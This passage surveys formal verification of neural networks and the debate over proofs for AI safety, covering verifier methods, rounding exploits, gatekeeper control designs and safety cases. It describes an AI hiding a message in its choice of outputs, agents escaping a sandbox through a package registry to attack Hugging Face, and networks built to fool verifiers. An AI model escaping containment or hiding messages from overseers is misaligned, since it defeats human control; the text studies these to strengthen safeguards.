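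Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, proved a translation in both directions for networks that combine ReLU, sigmoid and tanh with a less common function, NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1). To get from networks to Tarski's theory, they replace y = σ(x) with (eˣ + 1)y = eˣ. In the other direction, they build the logarithm from the activation functions. For x between 0 and 1,

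ln x = σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x).

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the network can express products of unknown numbers. This direction needs NLReLU. Without NLReLU, verifying the networks might be decidable even if Tarski's larger theory is not.

Allowing a small numerical error avoids the open problem. *Verisig* notes that the question becomes decidable if we can relax every constraint by a small amount δ. A violation that appears only after the relaxation may be a false alarm. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that finding a network's largest output to within a fixed error is NP-complete for both sigmoid and ReLU networks.

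A **graph network** takes a graph as input, such as a molecule with its atoms and bonds, and combines numbers stored at neighbouring points. One network accepts graphs of any size, so it represents infinitely many formulas. *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2022) showed that verification is impossible in general for networks that classify whole graphs of unlimited size.

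*Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks* (2025) proves that verification is undecidable for ReLU networks on undirected graphs. It proves the same for directed graphs if the network can also sum a value over the whole graph. The proof for directed graphs represents a whole number as a count of marked points. A graph can then encode a whole-number solution of a polynomial equation, and no program can decide which of these equations have such solutions.

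**Networks in a loop.** A recurrent network feeds its output back in as input. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that a ReLU network only four units wide can simulate any computation if it runs repeatedly with exact arithmetic, so whether it ever reaches a given region is undecidable. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) shows that the same question is undecidable for a network that controls a machine, even if the machine has trivial dynamics, all weights are whole numbers and there is only one starting state. In both cases, the numbers passed round the loop can serve as unlimited memory.

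**Transformers.** A transformer encoder reads a sequence of symbols and uses "attention" to let each position draw on information from the others. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, proved that no program can decide whether an encoder accepts any input at all, under these conditions:

- Inputs can have any length.
- The code for position i includes i and the sum of the numbers up to i.
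- A small ReLU network helps to score how well positions match, and attention goes only to the positions with the highest score.
- The arithmetic is exact, or its number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

The question becomes decidable if inputs have a maximum length, or if the encoder stores every number in a fixed number of bits, but it can still be extremely hard. In the table, NEXP is the exponential counterpart of NP, with certificates of exponential length. Complexity is measured relative to the length of the question, so it depends on how the maximum input length is written. A limit of a million takes a million tally marks but only seven decimal digits.

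| Network | Conditions | Is there a violating input? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Exact arithmetic | NP-complete |
| ReLU, sigmoid and tanh | Exact arithmetic | Open; decidable if Tarski's theory with exponentials is |
| ReLU, sigmoid and tanh | Fixed error allowed in the output | NP-complete |
| Graph network with ReLU | Graphs of any size | Undecidable |
| ReLU in a loop, width 4 | Step limit in tally marks | NP-complete |
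| ReLU in a loop, width 4 | Step limit in digits | NEXP-complete |
| ReLU in a loop, width 4 | No step limit | Undecidable |
| Transformer encoder | The four conditions above | Undecidable |
| Transformer encoder | Length limit in tally marks | NP-complete |
| Transformer encoder | Length limit in digits | NEXP-complete |
| Transformer encoder | Any length, fixed number of bits | Decidable, but at least as hard as any question in NEXP |

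A deployed language model has a maximum input length and uses a fixed number of bits, so questions about a single pass through it are decidable. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 symbols, there are more than 10⁹³ inputs of length 20. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier has to try every input in the worst case if it can only run the model. Reading the weights may make this unnecessary.

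### How verifiers search

Verifiers avoid most of the 2ⁿ cases by calculating bounds. Suppose x is between 0 and 2 in the example network. The first unit's output is then between 0 and 2 and the second's between 0 and 1, so y is between −1 and 2. These bounds are too loose to prove y ≤ 1, because they are calculated as if the two outputs could vary independently, when both depend on the same x. The eBPF verifier rejected a safe table lookup for the same reason.

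Splitting the range of x into smaller pieces doesn't solve this. On a piece from c to c + w, where c is at least 1, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 1 + w, which is still too high however small w is.

Linear bounds preserve the dependence on x. For any number z and any slope α between 0 and 1, ReLU(z) is at least αz. Since x is not negative, y equals x − ReLU(x − 1), which is at most x − α(x − 1). Setting α = 0 gives only y ≤ x, but setting α = 1 gives y ≤ 1 for the whole range, without splitting into cases.

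The winning verifier in 2026, α,β-CROWN, calculates linear bounds on a graphics processor and adjusts their slopes to tighten them. If the bounds don't show whether the property holds, it splits the problem, for example by treating one unit as active in one branch and inactive in the other, and calculates new bounds for each branch. This method is called branch and bound. Another competitor, NeuralSAT, also learns clauses from failed branches, as SAT solvers do.

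### Certificates for a separate checker

Verifiers can give wrong answers because they are complicated programs and most compute with rounded numbers. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN, 58 for nnenum and 94 for NeuralSAT, including reported violations without a valid counterexample. A false claim that a network is safe is harder to detect, because someone has to find a counterexample or already know the answer. One set of test problems therefore contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary search tends to miss. Another translates 100 propositional formulas, half of them satisfiable, into networks.

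*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) recommends certificates, so that people need to verify only a simple checker. The verifier Marabou can already produce certificates as trees with multipliers, as in the example. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* explains that if rounding causes Marabou to claim safety falsely, the check fails at the end of some branch and the user gets a warning.

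The first checker for these certificates was a C++ program that itself used rounded arithmetic. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) wrote a new one in Imandra, a programming language with exact arithmetic and a built-in prover. They proved that if a list of multipliers passes the check, the constraints on that branch have no solution. They also proved some facts about the code that handles the tree, but had not yet proved the whole checker correct. The new checker scales less well to large proofs than the C++ version.

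Certificates can be very large because the verifier records every bound it deduces, even those the proof doesn't need. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, trace which bounds each contradiction depends on and delete the rest. In their example, the verifier deduces that two units are inactive, but the final contradiction uses only one of these facts. On average, their best method made proofs 37 to 82 percent smaller, depending on the benchmark, and cut checking time by 30 to 88 percent. It added 7 to 20 percent to the verifier's running time.

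Producing proofs also slows a verifier because it has to turn off optimisations that the proof format doesn't support. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) therefore proposes proving the property for a simpler, abstract network and then connecting that proof to the original network.

*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) stores multipliers as exact fractions, so the checker does no rounding even if the solver does. It also proves that when linear constraints on d variables contradict each other, at most d + 1 of them are needed to show the contradiction. The certificate in the example uses this maximum, with five constraints on four variables.

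One can prove a verifier's method correct instead of checking a certificate for each answer. *TorchLean* (2026) does this in Lean for interval bounds. It also includes basic forms of linear bounds, but its developers were still working on α,β-CROWN's full search in February 2026.

The competition does not yet require certificates of safety, though the organisers name this as a longer-term goal. Certificates would be especially useful for tools like Vibecheck, the second-place entry, which its developers had Claude Code write over two months. The organisers recorded no incorrect results for Vibecheck, but a certificate would let users check each answer without relying on that record.

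### Rounding in the deployed network

Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of digits. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 needs one more digit than the format holds and rounds to 2²⁴, while in double precision it comes to 1. The order of operations can also change the result, and hardware that does many additions at once may change the order from one run to the next.

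*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used rounding errors to find counterexamples to the claims of two verifiers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that the problem remains even if the verifier handles rounding correctly, because it still proves a theorem about the network computed in exact arithmetic. They built networks whose behaviour changes depending on how the deployed system does its arithmetic. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

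A simple version of this trick works on the example network. Let d be the result of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, and change the output to y + 100(1 − d). In exact arithmetic, d is 1, so the output is still y and the proof that it never exceeds 1 is correct. In single precision, d is 0 and the output is y + 100. Checking the proof with exact fractions would not reveal this difference.

Someone has to plant such a detector, and rounding errors in an ordinary network are usually small, so a proof that leaves some margin probably holds for the deployed version too. Being certain requires a bound on the rounding error for that network on the hardware that runs it. Interval bounds can provide this if one knows which orders of addition give the smallest and largest results, but Szász and colleagues know of no method that works when the order varies unpredictably. They suggest fixed-point arithmetic, which has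 a known limit on rounding error, as a possible alternative.

Reasoning directly about the stored bits would also close the gap, but it can be computationally hard. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that, for networks with low-precision arithmetic and requirements stated in terms of bits, verification is at least as hard as any problem a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

Rounding also makes the competition difficult to judge. Earlier rules accepted a counterexample if its output came within a small tolerance of violating the requirement. The example network outputs exactly 1 whenever x is at least 1, so one tool could prove that y never exceeds 1 while another received credit for reporting x = 2 as a violation. Since 2026, a counterexample has to satisfy the input limits exactly. If its output counts as a violation only because of a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that reported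 it still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against tools that proved the property.

### What verifiers can handle now

In the competition's main track, α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck settled 3,108 properties in total. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then calculates bounds without splitting, settled 1,551. These results don't predict how a verifier would do on a new network, because the problem setters often removed problems that were very easy or had an obvious counterexample.

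| Benchmark | Parameters | Questions | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | Turn advice meets ten requirements |
| Cersyve | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 | A controlled system stays within a set of safe states |
| ml4acopf | 4,000 to 680,000 | 69 | Predicted power-grid settings respect physical limits, within a tolerance |
| ViT | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | An image keeps its label if no pixel changes by more than 1/255 of its range |
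| safeNLP | 4,000 | 1,080 | Every point in a region around a sentence's paraphrases gets the same label |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 18 | An image keeps its label when selected pixels change |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some questions about the large VGGNet16 network involve changing only one pixel, which leaves most units firmly active or inactive. The ViT networks are image transformers with only two or three layers, but their attention mechanism makes tight bounds harder to calculate.

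Training a network to be robust makes proofs easier but can lower its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe a network that correctly labels 83.5 percent of small test photographs. For 66 percent of the photographs, α,β-CROWN proved that the label stays correct if no pixel changes by more than 2/255 of its range. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of 8/255, had an accuracy of 57.2 percent and a proved share of 35.5 percent. Across six such networks, 2,994 of 60,000 questions remained undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

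Simple bounds can be calculated for larger networks. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) evaluates a system called Scepter on networks with up to 13.6 million units. Bounds calculated for a network this large may still be too loose to prove anything useful.

Language models are even harder to verify. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applied the verifier CORA to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. Each run analysed one sentence and one of the model's blocks, with a median time of 1.4 minutes, so the analysis did not cover the model's behaviour on all inputs.

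### Proofs about small transformers

One can also prove how often a model is right. Gross and colleagues did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) for small transformers that read a list of numbers and output the largest.

The simplest proof is to run the model on every list and count the correct answers. With lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, that takes 64⁴ runs, or about 17 million, and each further number multiplies the runs by 64. Gross and colleagues instead used an explanation of how the model works, the kind that mechanistic interpretability aims to produce. If the model attends mostly to the largest number and then copies it to the output, a proof can cover many lists at once by bounding how much attention the other numbers receive and how far they can shift the result.

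*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program that takes the model's weights and an explanation, and returns a guaranteed lower bound on the model's accuracy. The bound is valid even if the explanation is wrong, but it will then be weak. A more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound, so the bound's tightness also measures how good the explanation is.

These proofs do not yet cover realistic models. The transformers had only one layer, made up of attention alone, and the researchers could not shorten the part of the proof about copying by much. The main obstacle was what they call structureless errors, small deviations that the explanation doesn't account for. A proof has to assume that these all push the output in the worst direction, so the bound it proves gets looser with each step. Gross and colleagues suggest that one could assume a typical case instead, but this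 would give an estimate rather than a guarantee. Wu and colleagues in 2024 and Jaburi and colleagues in 2025 developed the method further.

### Why none of these properties amounts to "harmless"

A verifier needs a formula that separates acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones. Such formulas exist for tasks like finding the largest number in a list or keeping a power line within its limits. For image labels, the usual property is only that the label stays the same when the pixels of a given image change slightly. A network that labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign satisfies this property if it makes the same mistake after every such change. The proof covers only slight changes to that image, not all pictures of stop signs.

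Of the competition's benchmarks, safeNLP is the closest to chatbot behaviour. It is meant to help a chatbot recognise when a user asks whether it is human, or asks for medical advice that could be dangerous. Its designers generate paraphrases of a sentence and use the language model Sentence-BERT to turn each one into a list of numbers. They find the smallest box that contains all these lists, treated as points, and the verifier tries to prove that a small network gives every point in the box the right label. But other paraphrases may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover Sentence-BERT or the chatbot's reply.

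No one has a formula for "this reply harms nobody". Whether a reply does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next, so the formula would have to include a model of the world outside the network. One could instead train a second network to recognise harmful text, and try to prove that it classifies every reply as harmless. But like the judge that Melo and colleagues proposed, the second network might be wrong about what is harmful, so even a correct proof would not guarantee that the replies are harmless.

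## Can a checked proof show that an AI system is safe in the world?

A checked proof can show that an AI system meets a formal specification in every situation that a formal description of the world allows. A proof checker cannot verify that the description fits the world or that the specification captures what people intended. Supporters of proofs for advanced AI systems accept this. They disagree with critics mainly about how good such descriptions can get.

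### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a guarantee, such as a proof, that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model allows.

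Suppose an AI system controls the drain of a water tank that overflows above 100 units. The world model allows any inflow from 0 to 5 units a minute, and an open drain removes 8. The specification is that the level never exceeds 100. The AI system may keep the drain closed to save water, but a small gatekeeper program checks the level once a minute and opens the drain if the level is above 95.

"The level is at most 100" is then an invariant. If the level is 95 or less, a minute's inflow brings it to at most 100. If it is above 95, the open drain lowers it by at least 3. The proof does not depend on how the AI system makes its decisions, so the system can be a neural network that nobody understands. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, rely on the same point when they propose that even inscrutable AI systems should have to supply safety proofs for their actions. They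 also make the much stronger claim that building systems to meet proved requirements is the only path to safe and controlled artificial general intelligence.

The tank's world model does not predict the inflow or give probabilities for it. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, calls this kind of model a sound overapproximation in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Such a model allows everything that can really happen, and perhaps more, so it can support a proof even if it is vague.

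The gatekeeper checks only that opening the drain a minute from now will still prevent an overflow, not whether the AI system's plan for next week is safe. Ammann describes a general version, the black-box simplex architecture, in which a simple backup controller takes over whenever the advanced controller is about to put the system in a state from which the backup couldn't recover.

Some guarantees in this family are not proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked, and the table lists some of their levels.

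| Component | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 0: none, with assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: models of causes and probabilities that experts have fully audited | 4: models verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| Specification (0 to 7) | 1: human judges' intuitions | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
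| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 9: a proved upper limit on the probability of failure |

They want a verifier at level 8 or above for strong guarantees. At level 8, a search that stops early still includes a calculation of how much it has not covered. A level 6 search lacks this calculation, so its estimate of the risk on any given day may be wrong. Ammann acknowledges this weakness but notes that the estimate becomes more trustworthy with more computation.

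Even if every output passes the verifier, an AI system may be able to misuse its choice among acceptable outputs. If 1,024 delivery schedules meet the specification, the choice of one can carry a hidden 10-bit message. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the system's solution is the only acceptable one. The system can then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. But proving that no other schedule is acceptable may be much harder than checking one schedule, because the proof must cover all of them. A less demanding alternative is to limit how much information the choice can carry.

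### What the proof depends on

The tank can still overflow even if the proof about it is correct. Kang and Kim list four conditions that must hold before an accepted proof shows that a deployed system is safe, and the proof doesn't establish any of them.

| Condition | How it could fail for the tank | What a machine can do |
|---|---|---|
| The checker is sound | It accepts a faulty proof | Run other checkers, or check a proof that the checker is correct |
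| The theory is consistent | It proves every statement, including that the tank is safe | Check a consistency proof in a stronger theory, whose own consistency is then in question |
| The definitions mean what people intended | "Level" means the sensor's reading, and the sensor is stuck | Test the specification on examples and look for contradictions |
| The model fits the deployed system | A storm brings 9 units a minute | Compare measurements with the model |

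Given further assumptions, a machine can check proofs that the checker is sound and the theory is consistent, because both are universal claims about mathematical objects. The other two conditions concern people's intentions and the physical world. A machine can find evidence that one of them fails, such as a measured inflow of 9, but no formal derivation can establish that they hold.

A security failure in July 2026 shows how a model of a system can fail to match the real system. OpenAI was running agents built on an unreleased AI model on hacking tasks inside an isolated environment. The only component with internet access was a registry that supplied software packages, and its access was limited. According to Kang and Kim, OpenAI had tested the environment assuming that the registry only fetched packages, but agents could also make it send other kinds of requests. The agents got out through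 the registry, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Nobody had proved that environment safe, but Kang and Kim point out that a proof based on the same description of the registry would have been valid and the agents would still have escaped.

They also argue that different proofs can share the checker and the definitions as well as the theory, so only the model is new each time. This is too optimistic about definitions, because a new kind of system usually needs a new specification.

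### Can the world model be good enough?

In the 1980s, before the current proposals, James Fetzer argued that proving properties of an abstract program cannot guarantee that they hold when the program runs on a physical computer. Paulson (2025) replies in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that this argument refutes only people who think verification makes testing unnecessary. He adds that *E* = *mc*² is also a mathematical theorem, yet it has dramatic effects in the real world.

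Dickson (2024) uses a more practical example in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool, PropCheck, on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. The guarantee covered faults in the code, but not the landing itself or a short circuit in the lander's computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20 percent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate from about 50 percent to about 40 percent.

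Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridge building as a more encouraging precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of civil engineering brought the rate below 0.4 percent per decade. This is good evidence for building with explicit models and safety margins, but weaker evidence for formal proofs, since bridge builders made most of that progress without them. Dickson points out that models of bridges give estimates of failure rather than guarantees.

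Ammann replies that this is a false choice, because one can prove an upper limit on a probability, and adds that the approach does not promise complete safety. This fits the 2024 proposal, whose definition allows probabilistic limits. Dickson's criticism applies better to Tegmark and Omohundro, who write that physical, digital and even social systems "can be precisely modeled as formal systems".

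Both sides use DNA synthesis machines, which make DNA to order, as a test case. Dickson argues that the only precise way to predict whether a new virus is harmful is to simulate its effects in a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Collecting the initial data would also be hard. Mapping a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

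Ammann responds with another overapproximation. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, one could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This requires modelling only a tiny patch of cell membrane for each pair. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann says that a full system of this kind is beyond current capabilities. It also wouldn't cover DNA inserted directly into human cells, which Dickson mentions, or toxins, which bacteria can make without a virus.

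Omohundro's design is simpler. A biosafety board approves a list of sequences, and the synthesiser provably makes nothing else. The proof then concerns only what the machine can make, so nobody has to simulate a body. Dalrymple and colleagues also mention synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. But in one of their longer examples, an AI system has to verify that a sequence's risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit, and Dickson's objection fully applies to that version.

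In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why they expect it not to.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. A written threat model does this too, but a proof adds certainty that the listed assumptions are sufficient, because the conclusion follows from them in every case. This adds little for one tank, but with a thousand connected tanks, people could easily overlook a combination of events that a proof would have to cover.

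Hatfield-Dodds also argues that large networks have far too many weights for verification tools to handle, and that treating rounded numbers as real numbers makes the results irrelevant. The rounding errors in verified networks support part of this argument. A gatekeeper avoids the difficulty by checking proposed actions instead of the network, but it must still account for the combined effect of many small actions.

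Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must exist. This does not follow. An attacker needs a model good enough to find one plan that works, which is an existence claim, but a defender needs a model that covers every plan, which is a universal claim and may require knowing much more about the world.

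**Adversaries.** Omohundro argues that powerful AI systems will find and exploit any weakness they can, so a complex system without a safety proof is likely to be unsafe. Tests protect poorly against an opponent who is better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. He and Tegmark write that no intelligence can "do what is provably impossible".

The case for proofs is strong for software that AI systems may attack. But a proof can show that an action is impossible only within a model, and a capable attacker will also look for differences between the model and the machine. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people have hacked formally verified systems by interfering with the physical behaviour of the hardware. They therefore also want proofs for sensors, memory and processors, along with hardware that detects tampering and erases its keys. Each of these proofs needs its own physical model.

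**Identifying the machine.** Dickson asks how a buyer could know that the machine in front of them matches the one described in a proof, with no altered circuit or manufacturing defect. He expects that someone would have to inspect it continuously. A user of an internet chatbot has no machine to inspect. Ammann proposes cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to a particular system, but concedes that these also require untampered hardware.

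**Help from AI.** Dickson doubts that AI systems will do much to improve the modelling before they are dangerously capable. Ammann expects narrower AI assistants to draft models and find counterexamples, while people audit the result. AI systems have since become much better at writing proofs. But in the tests of verified programming, they did far worse on some tasks when they also had to write the specification, which gives Dickson's view some support.

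The two agree about chatbots. Ammann does not consider the approach promising for them, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. She also excludes problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She recommends the approach for well-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas in the sources discussed here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan had three parts: tools for writing models and proofs, an AI system trained to use them, and applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page describes an £18 million award for the second part, to a non-profit with strong security. ARIA's *Funded projects* explains that other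 teams would then use the resulting "gatekeeper AI" in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

In 2025, ARIA abandoned the £18 million award and put the money into the tools instead. The programme's leadership explained in an interview published that November (ARIA, 2025) that it now expected many of the needed capabilities to arrive soon by default.

ARIA later cancelled the second phase of the applications work, which was to deploy AI systems with quantitative guarantees in physical settings. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, this was because the plan had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and this turned out to be wrong. Ammann took over as director, with Dalrymple as technical adviser.

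Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, adds that international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. In a funding call that closed on 1 July 2026, it sought teams to build and verify security-critical components, and other teams to attack them.

The tools are meant to let many AI agents work on one large formal model at once. Their database would accept a change only with a proof that it respects the stated constraints. The database would also store certificates for systems that contain neural networks. One example is a function that provably decreases at every step, which shows that a controlled machine settles into a stable state. An AI system can search for such a function, and a small checker can confirm that it decreases as required.

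The most concrete application on the programme page is in medicine supply chains. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chain processes, and is working with companies on possible uses. This is preparatory work, and the page does not describe a deployed AI system with a proved guarantee. The programme therefore provides little evidence so far about whether world models can be good enough. It changed direction in response to the speed of AI progress and to politics, so the change is not evidence that the mathematics failed.

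### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Kang and Kim's condition about definitions applies to mathematics as well as to safety. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If someone leaves "positive" out of the formal statement, an AI system can refute that statement with 0³ + 1³ = 1³, but this doesn't refute Fermat's theorem. Lean's definition of subtraction can also mislead. On the natural numbers, it gives 2 − 3 = 0 because there are no negative natural numbers, so a formal claim about differences may not mean what it appears to mean.

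In 2025, Aristotle, an AI theorem prover from the company Harmonic, found a Lean proof for the easier version of number 124 in an online list of problems posed by Paul Erdős. The problem asks when every large enough whole number is a sum of distinct powers of certain bases, such as 3, 4 and 7. The formal statement allowed these sums to include 1, which is any base raised to the power 0. An earlier paper by Erdős and three colleagues had also posed a harder version that excluded 1, which the proof did not settle.

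The difference matters because without 1 the statement needs another condition. For instance, if every base is a multiple of 3, so is every sum. Lean's check could not show which version people cared about. Mathematicians noticed the difference by comparing the formal statement with the papers.

The same question applies on a larger scale to the manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026. Kang and Kim report that an unreleased model produced them after OpenAI gave it roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI warned that it had not formalised every result and that some unformalised ones could have issues.

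One of the formalised results is that the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers, is never 0 at a complex number whose real part is greater than 7/8. This would be a major advance on the Riemann hypothesis. It was one of two results that OpenAI did not produce by its standard procedure.

The catalogue's "unchecked" review status does not mean that Lean rejected the formal proofs or was never run on them. Even if Lean accepts them all, people still have to confirm that each formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. For the zeta function this is manageable, because the statement is short and many people use the same library definition.

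Safety specifications are harder to review because there is often no accepted informal statement to compare them with. Nobody has a formula for harmless advice from a chatbot, for example. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but this requires a reliable way to read a network's beliefs. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* argues from information theory that any specification of an ambiguous concept such as harm must be incomplete.

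An incomplete specification can still be useful if it forbids more than it needs to. The tank's gatekeeper works without a definition of harm, though it sometimes wastes water by opening the drain when no overflow was coming. This works because people can say in advance which water levels are safe. For a system that gives advice, there may be no simple set of replies that is both safe and useful.

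### Where the probabilities come from

Many safety claims concern probabilities. First-order probability logic has no complete proof system. A machine can still check a particular derivation of a bound on a probability, but not whether the figures people put into it are accurate.

Suppose engineers estimate that in any year the chance of an inflow above 5 units a minute is at most 0.4 percent, the chance of a jammed drain is at most 0.3 percent, and the chance of a sensor failure is at most 0.2 percent. If the tank can overflow only when at least one of these happens, the chance of an overflow is at most 0.9 percent a year. A checker can confirm this, because the probability that at least one event happens is never more than the sum of the separate probabilities. If the inflow figure should have been 4 percent, the derivation is still correct, but the conclusion may be false.

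Stronger conclusions often require assuming independence. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of two redundant components. If their failures are independent, one can multiply their failure rates. But components that share a power supply may fail together, just as two proof checkers may contain the same mistake.

The calculation can also account for uncertainty about the world model. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues suppose that a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. They conclude that a system that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model will do so in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

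For the tank, let ε be one in a million per minute. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the guaranteed probability of a safe year is only about 59 percent. That figure requires ε to limit the chance of an error at each step given no earlier error. If ε limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, the guaranteed probability is only 1 − nε, or about 47 percent. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest checking a system for a short period and then checking it again, which keeps n small for each guarantee. But the risk still accumulates over the year unless people use the pauses to correct the model.

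Tests are one source for the value of ε, but they provide weaker evidence than one might expect. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing its test driver, it probably fails less than once per million miles. But a car that fails exactly once per million miles on average has a 37 percent chance of passing this test. Reducing that chance to 5 percent would take about three million miles. The result would also apply only to similar conditions, and Dalrymple and colleagues mention that other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars.

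### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can combine proofs with tests, statistics and expert judgement. A safety case for the tank might contain these steps.

| Claim | Support | What a machine can check |
|---|---|---|
| The level stays at or below 100 if the inflow, drain and sensor behave as the model allows | Formal proof | The whole step |
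| The three kinds of failure have yearly chances of at most 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 percent | Weather records, tests and maintenance reports | The statistics, but not whether past data represent the future |
| The tank cannot overflow in any other way | Engineers' review | Whether known hazards are on the list |
| The chance of an overflow is at most 0.9 percent a year | The claims above | The whole step |
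| This risk is acceptable | A decision by the people responsible or affected | Whether the figure is below the chosen limit |

The claim that the tank cannot overflow in any other way is usually the hardest to support. It resembles a universal claim, but nobody has a complete list of cases or a program that can generate one. For example, someone might fill the tank from a hose. In the July 2026 breach, the registry was a route out of the environment that the tests had not covered.

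Dalrymple and colleagues argue that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to show that a system is safe. They want quantitative safety cases, so that society can set limits on how often harmful events of a given size may happen. Regulators could then challenge each assumption. Dalrymple and colleagues accept empirical as well as theoretical arguments, and they do not require every number to come from a proof.

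In a revised thesis from 2026, Ammann calls for more than a valid proof, including ways to help people audit specifications and assumptions, because faster proof search leaves these as the main things to trust. Ammann also calls for monitors that compare observations with the model while the system runs, and procedures for the people affected to deliberate about acceptable risks.

The thesis treats Dickson's question about identifying the machine as unsolved. A regulator who receives a company's safety case needs good reason to believe that the proof is about the system in question. Sometimes the regulator must check this without seeing the company's confidential information.

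Ammann also suggests specifications that compare what happens with a system to what would happen without it. For the tank, one could require that the AI system's control add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an overflow. This excludes overflows that storms would have caused anyway. But it requires a model of what would have happened without the system, which nobody can observe directly.

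How much of a safety case a machine can check depends on the system. For the tank, the proof covers every decision the AI system could make, so people need to use judgement mainly about the weather, the equipment and the list of hazards. For a general-purpose chatbot, the central claim has to rest on tests and judgement. Proofs can still support narrower claims in the same safety case, for example that the software around the chatbot never sends a message without a user's approval.
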